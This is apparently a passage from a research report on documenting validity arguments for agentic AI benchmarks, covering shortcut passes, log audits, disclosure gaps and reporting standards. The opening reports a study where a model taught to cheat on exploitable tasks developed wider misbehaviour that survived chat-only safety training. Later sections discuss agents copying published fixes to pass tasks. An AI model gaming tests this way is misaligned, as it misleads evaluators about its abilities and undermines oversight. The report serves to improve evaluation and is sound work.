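Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation before deciding whether to release it would have seen reassuring but misleading results, because the tests left out the agentic tasks where it still misbehaved.

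The researchers deliberately chose exploitable environments and taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment shows that such training can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does in practice. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but developed much less of the other misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that does forbidden things.

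That remedy protects the model's behaviour elsewhere but does not correct the score. A model that has learned to cheat will probably use shortcuts to pass more tasks in the next flawed test, and evaluators will find it harder to tell how capable it is. Closing the shortcut prevents both problems if developers also replace the old copies of the test they train on. Evaluators who publish a repaired benchmark should therefore tell developers which versions were exploitable, so developers can check whether a model was trained on one of them.

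## What should a validity argument for an agentic evaluation document?

Evaluators should publish a score with the reasoning that leads from it to a claim and the facts readers need to interpret it. These facts include whether the agent could access the answers, how many runs crashed, who checked the logs, and which versions of the environment were exploitable. Without a record of the exploitable versions, a developer can't find out whether a model trained on one of them.

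### A record for each inference

The table's first two entries specify the claim, and the rest follow Kane's four inferences. The last column describes an invented evaluation in which an agent has attempted 100 tasks like the calendar job, and a company is deciding whether to give the agent the first attempt at new bugs.

| Inference | What to document | Entry in the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
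| Claim | The claim, its intended uses and its excluded uses | The agent can repair at least half of well-described Python bugs that have no published fix. Intended use: first attempts at new bugs, with human review. Excluded uses: merging code without review, ranking vendors |
| Claim | The construct and the permitted routes to success | Repairing a fault from a bug report. The agent may use manuals, libraries and earlier history, but not later versions or the grader's files |
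| Scoring | Versions of the environment, harness, grader, scaffold and model | A fingerprint of each container, the exact version of all code, the model's name and the run date |
| Scoring | Checks before release | A do-nothing agent passed no tasks. Nobody ran the reference solver until later, when it failed eight tasks |
| Scoring | Coverage of the log audit and accuracy of the judge | A model judge read all 60 passing logs. Corrected for its errors, about 15 are shortcut passes |
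| Scoring | Known faults and their effect on the score | Later history exposed, eight tasks unsolvable. The rate is between 49% and 65% |
| Generalization | Resources, number of runs and failed runs | One run per task, with two hours and $5 for each. No crashes |
| Generalization | What the evaluator told the agent | The full prompts, which had no rule about later versions |
| Extrapolation | Evidence of transfer to real work | None yet |
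| Decision | The decision rule | The agent gets first attempts if its rate without published fixes is at least 50% |
| All four | Events that require a new audit | A new model, scaffold or prompt, a changed environment, a newly reported shortcut |

Entries can affect one another. For example, the prompts did not forbid reading later versions, so the copied fixes spoil the measurement but are not evidence that the agent disobeys instructions.

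A validity argument can state the excluded uses of an evaluation in one sentence. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) presents 18 test items on matters such as whether a model can tell an instruction from a quotation of one. Reynolds intends them for diagnosing faults in items, graders and particular model set-ups. Reynolds rules out using them to certify a model for deployment, rank vendors or score safety in general, each of which would need its own evidence.

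The permitted routes to an answer matter because an agent may reach the correct answer without using the skill being tested. In a Hugging Face guide, agents fit curves to the peaks in a graphene spectrum and report a ratio that indicates defects in the material. According to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a script that only read the peak heights got the right ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide adds a check on the fitted values.

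A version name can refer to different things at different times. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that the owner of a container can later attach the same tag to different contents. A digest is safer because it is computed from the contents and changes whenever they do. Providers also redirect model names to newer models without notice, so the record needs the run date.

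Resource limits can explain large differences between scores. The Korean summary cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which switching scaffolds lowered the same OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap narrowed when the agents had more time, so the audit attributed it more to the time limit than to ability. Readers could not have determined this from the model's name and score alone.

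The record should also state how many runs failed for technical reasons, because either including those runs in the score or dropping them can bias it. *Rollout Cards* (2026) audits 50 popular code repositories for running and scoring agents and finds none that reports failed runs beside the score. In 11 of the audit's scored entries, the software includes such failures in the score without disclosing this, and in 31 it drops them without a visible count.

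Evaluators who use a model judge should report how many real shortcuts it finds and how many honest runs it flags, because agreement with human labels is not enough. If 45 of 60 passes are honest, a judge that labels every pass honest agrees with the human labels 75% of the time but finds no shortcuts. Reynolds found this problem in a pilot with 54 outputs. A model judge agreed with the author's labels between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, depending on the kind of label, but most of these figures were close to what it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. For safety risk, its agreement was below that baseline.

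Evaluators should say which graders they tried besides the one they used. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) recommends reporting every scoring protocol considered, the reasons for the choice, and how much the result changes under the alternatives. Otherwise an evaluator could try several graders and publish the most flattering result.

A validity argument can report audit findings alongside the original score. The tool by Sediqin and colleagues leaves each recorded score unchanged and adds four checks: whether the benchmark's own grader reproduces the result, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent's final report was true, and whether repeated runs agree. Of 84 recorded passes on professional tasks, only 19 passed all four checks. The other 65 may still have been deserved, since a pass also fails the first check if nobody can rerun its grader offline.

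An audit covers a benchmark as it was on one date. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a continuous review of Terminal-Bench that combines users' reports, logs, AI-assisted checks and human decisions. The review found issues in roughly a third of the benchmark. The paper sorts these issues into environment faults, mismatches between instructions and grading, and tasks that drift as the outside world changes. Because tasks can drift, a benchmark can need a new audit even if nobody has edited it, for example when the reference solver starts to fail.

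A new audit may be a reason to retire a benchmark, but not necessarily for every purpose. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) treats deprecation as a judgement that people should not trust a benchmark in a particular context. A benchmark that can no longer distinguish between the best agents may still be useful for checking a small, cheap agent.

### An evaluation that cannot settle the decision

In the invented evaluation, the agent passed 60 of 100 tasks, but about 15 of those passes came from copying the official fix. Of the 40 tasks it failed, eight are unsolvable. The evaluator found the unsolvable tasks by running the reference solver on all 100 tasks, not only those the agent failed, so removing them should not bias the score.

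That leaves 92 tasks. The agent's pass rate without the fixes is between 45/92 (49%) and 60/92 (65%), depending on how many of the 15 tasks with copied fixes it could have solved itself. The company's 50% threshold requires 46 passes, so the company cannot decide from the score alone.

The bottom of the range is only one pass below the threshold, so the estimate of 15 shortcut passes matters. It comes from a model judge and a correction for that judge's errors. A different correction in an earlier section gave three shortcut passes, which would raise the bottom of the range to 57/92, or 62%, and the company could then accept the agent without another run. Someone should therefore read the 60 passing logs before another run, which would take ten hours at ten minutes each.

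If the reader confirms about 15 shortcut passes, the evaluator has to remove the later history and confirm that the reference solver still passes all 92 tasks. The evaluator then has to rerun the agent on all 92, not just the 15, with everything else unchanged. Running each task five times would show how much of the result is due to chance.

The decision rule determines whether the new result settles the matter. Suppose the agent now passes 52 of 92 tasks in a typical run, or 57%. The tasks are a sample of the bugs the company might meet, so the 95% interval for one run extends from about 46% to 66%. People will review the agent's repairs, so a wrong decision would waste little more than the reviewers' time, and the company can reasonably act on the best estimate of 57%. If it wanted to merge repairs without review, it might require the whole interval to be above 50%, which would take at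 least 56 passes in a single run. A rule of "at least 50%" leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to the best estimate or the whole interval.

Before the new run, the evidence supports this claim:

> With working tools, a budget of $5 per task and no access to the published fixes, the agent would repair about 49% to 65% of the benchmark's 92 solvable Python bugs. This range includes the company's 50% threshold, so the company should wait for a rerun of all 92 tasks with the fixes removed.

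### How little do benchmark papers disclose?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not tell which to cite. They then examined twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight on agent benchmarks and four on older static tests such as MMLU. A single auditor read each paper and its public repository and scored up to five fields as disclosed (1), partly disclosed (0.5) or absent (0).

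| Field | Agent benchmarks (8) | Static benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of failures by type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none identified its environment by a digest. The gap between the agent and static papers comes mostly from cost, benchmark version and failure counts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the environment field lowers the agent mean because the static papers don't have it, but removing that field from their scores would lower the agent mean slightly, to about 0.36.

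Twelve papers are too few to represent the literature, and a second auditor could reasonably change some scores. For two of the agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had only the abstract and the repository. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later reports that use them. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20, partly because it tested models without an agent scaffold.

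Good disclosure also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. AgentBench had the highest disclosure score of the eight agent papers, 0.70, partly because it includes a table that counts how runs ended in each environment. But BenchJack later passed all of AgentBench's database questions without solving them. None of the five fields covers exposed answers, shortcut passes or the accuracy of a log audit, so a paper could score 1.0 and still leave out much of a validity argument.

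Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They conclude that harnesses should write the record automatically, because reviewers are unlikely to catch everything authors leave out.

### Which inferences do existing standards cover?

Three proposals specify what evaluators should publish. The reporting part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from UIUC Kang Lab has 13 items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release the content, test conditions, responses and scores for every test item. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in developing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

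| | Checklist's reporting items | Item-level data release | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The capability, how it relates to what the benchmark measures, and whether the subject is a model or an agent | Data that can reveal a mismatch with the stated construct | The capability and the threat it is relevant to |
| Scoring | Steps to prevent and correct flaws, and the effect of those that remain | Every response and its score | The grading method, quality control and agreement between graders |
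| Generalization | Confidence intervals or similar statistics | Data on which items separate models and which are redundant | Number of runs and uncertainty |
| Extrapolation | Human or other non-AI baselines | Little direct evidence | The threat model, human baselines and the safeguards active during the test |
| Decision | No item | No item | Results that would rule a capability in or out, and disagreements about the conclusion |

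Of the three, only STREAM covers the decision. Developers who follow it also state what evidence would show their conclusion is wrong, whether they registered those conditions in advance, and how long they had to interpret the results before release. These entries make it harder to choose a favourable interpretation after seeing the scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM, although all three reports predate it.

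However, STREAM was not designed for agents. It has no entries for environment version, exposed answers or log audits, and McCaslin and colleagues say it addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. An evaluator with a cyber range could take the threat model and decision entries from STREAM and the flaw entries from the checklist. Data on each test task would let outsiders verify many of those entries. For an agent, the record of each task should include the full log, since the final response alone would not show whether the agent had copied the answer.

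None of the three helps much with extrapolation. A human baseline shows how difficult the tasks are for people, but not whether an agent that passes them can do the job. To show that, the evaluator needs something like METR's study, in which software maintainers reviewed patches.

On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of models and agents. The draft covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. These three parts correspond most closely to the claim, scoring and generalization in a validity argument. In a comment on the draft, Princeton SAgE's *NIST benchmark reliability* argues that accuracy is not a sufficient objective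 and that evaluators should also aim to measure reliability.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded the interpretation of results from the best-practice document it published in July. It also excluded agentic evaluations because scaffolds and sandboxes raise further problems, though it noted that many of the document's practices apply to agentic evaluations.

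*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) covers the benchmark's whole life cycle and gives more attention to extrapolation. Steunebrink wants tasks to have real business or industrial value and domain experts to write or specify them. For scoring, Steunebrink recommends isolating each run, securing the environment, comparing model judges with human judges, and testing the grader with control submissions. The paper also addresses the trade-off between keeping an environment fixed and keeping it current. Builders who follow this advice will have better evidence to report, but readers still need a record of which steps the builders took.

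### What do laws and official codes require?

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific and calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity concerns whether a result is sound within the test, so an exposed answer or a broken grader would undermine it. External validity corresponds to extrapolation, and reproducibility means others can get consistent results under the same conditions.

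Signatories also have to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's abilities. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which can be agents' logs. This is useful, but five logs are too few for an audit. In the invented evaluation, five logs drawn at random from the 100 would have only about a 56% chance of including at least one of the 15 shortcut passes.

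California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The summaries don't have to include environment versions, log audits or known faults, so a developer could comply without publishing enough information for readers to check a score.

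Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. How much these audits improve evaluations will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a developer ran the tests in its framework could approve a developer whose tests expose many of the answers.

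### Cost, secrecy and empty paperwork

Much of this documentation takes little extra work, because the harness already has the versions, prompts, limits, token counts and errors. Moghadasi and Ghaderi supply patches, each about 30 lines long, that make two open-source agent tools write a record at the end of every run. Large data releases are feasible too. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

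Reading logs, labelling them by hand and rerunning tasks are still expensive, so evaluators can reasonably do more of this work when the stakes are higher. The maintainer of a small leaderboard could just state that nobody has audited the logs, so that readers can discount the scores. A developer that uses a low hacking score to justify weaker safeguards should have the logs audited.

Models may learn published tasks and solutions in training or find them online, and logs can leak solutions as well. But evaluators can publish the versions, audit results, judge accuracy and fault counts without publishing the tasks. They can also publish a digest of the hidden task set, so that an auditor can later confirm it hasn't changed, and release tasks after retiring them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme to test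 models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process images and text.

Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, points out that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on. Outside researchers were able to discover that τ-bench gives credit for empty replies because they had access to the benchmark. Evaluators who keep a test private should therefore give some outsiders access to it.

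Gated access also helps protect trade secrets, such as a developer's prompts and scaffold. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers remove sensitive details from the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. They propose this mainly for information that could help someone misuse a model, but it also works for trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version.

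The value of such a statement depends on the outsider's independence. METR learned more about Anthropic's monitoring from unpublished examples, but Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Readers would have more reason to trust an auditor who could publish an unfavourable conclusion without permission.

Complete documentation can still describe a bad test, or describe a test falsely. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which deliberately manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. One remedy is to grade the evidence for each entry. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) does this in a scheme that rates how well developers have engineered an agent, from zero to seven stripes. It ranks documentation as the weakest evidence and independent testing as the strongest, and an agent cannot earn more than two stripes without evidence from runs. When the researchers assessed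 30 public agents from code and documentation alone, 17 earned one stripe and one earned two. They could not determine a level for the other 12.

A validity argument could rank the evidence for each claim by strength. For the claim that the agent cannot reach the answers, the evaluator's word is the weakest evidence. A list of every file the agent can read, made from inside the finished container, is stronger, and a failed attempt by an outside team to find the answers is stronger still.

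Even outside reviewers' conclusions depend on the evidence they receive. When Naik and colleagues had model judges assess the same evidence a second time, 27 of 30 agents received the same result. When they changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 agents received the same result. An audit report should therefore list the files, logs and systems the auditor examined, and any the developer withheld.
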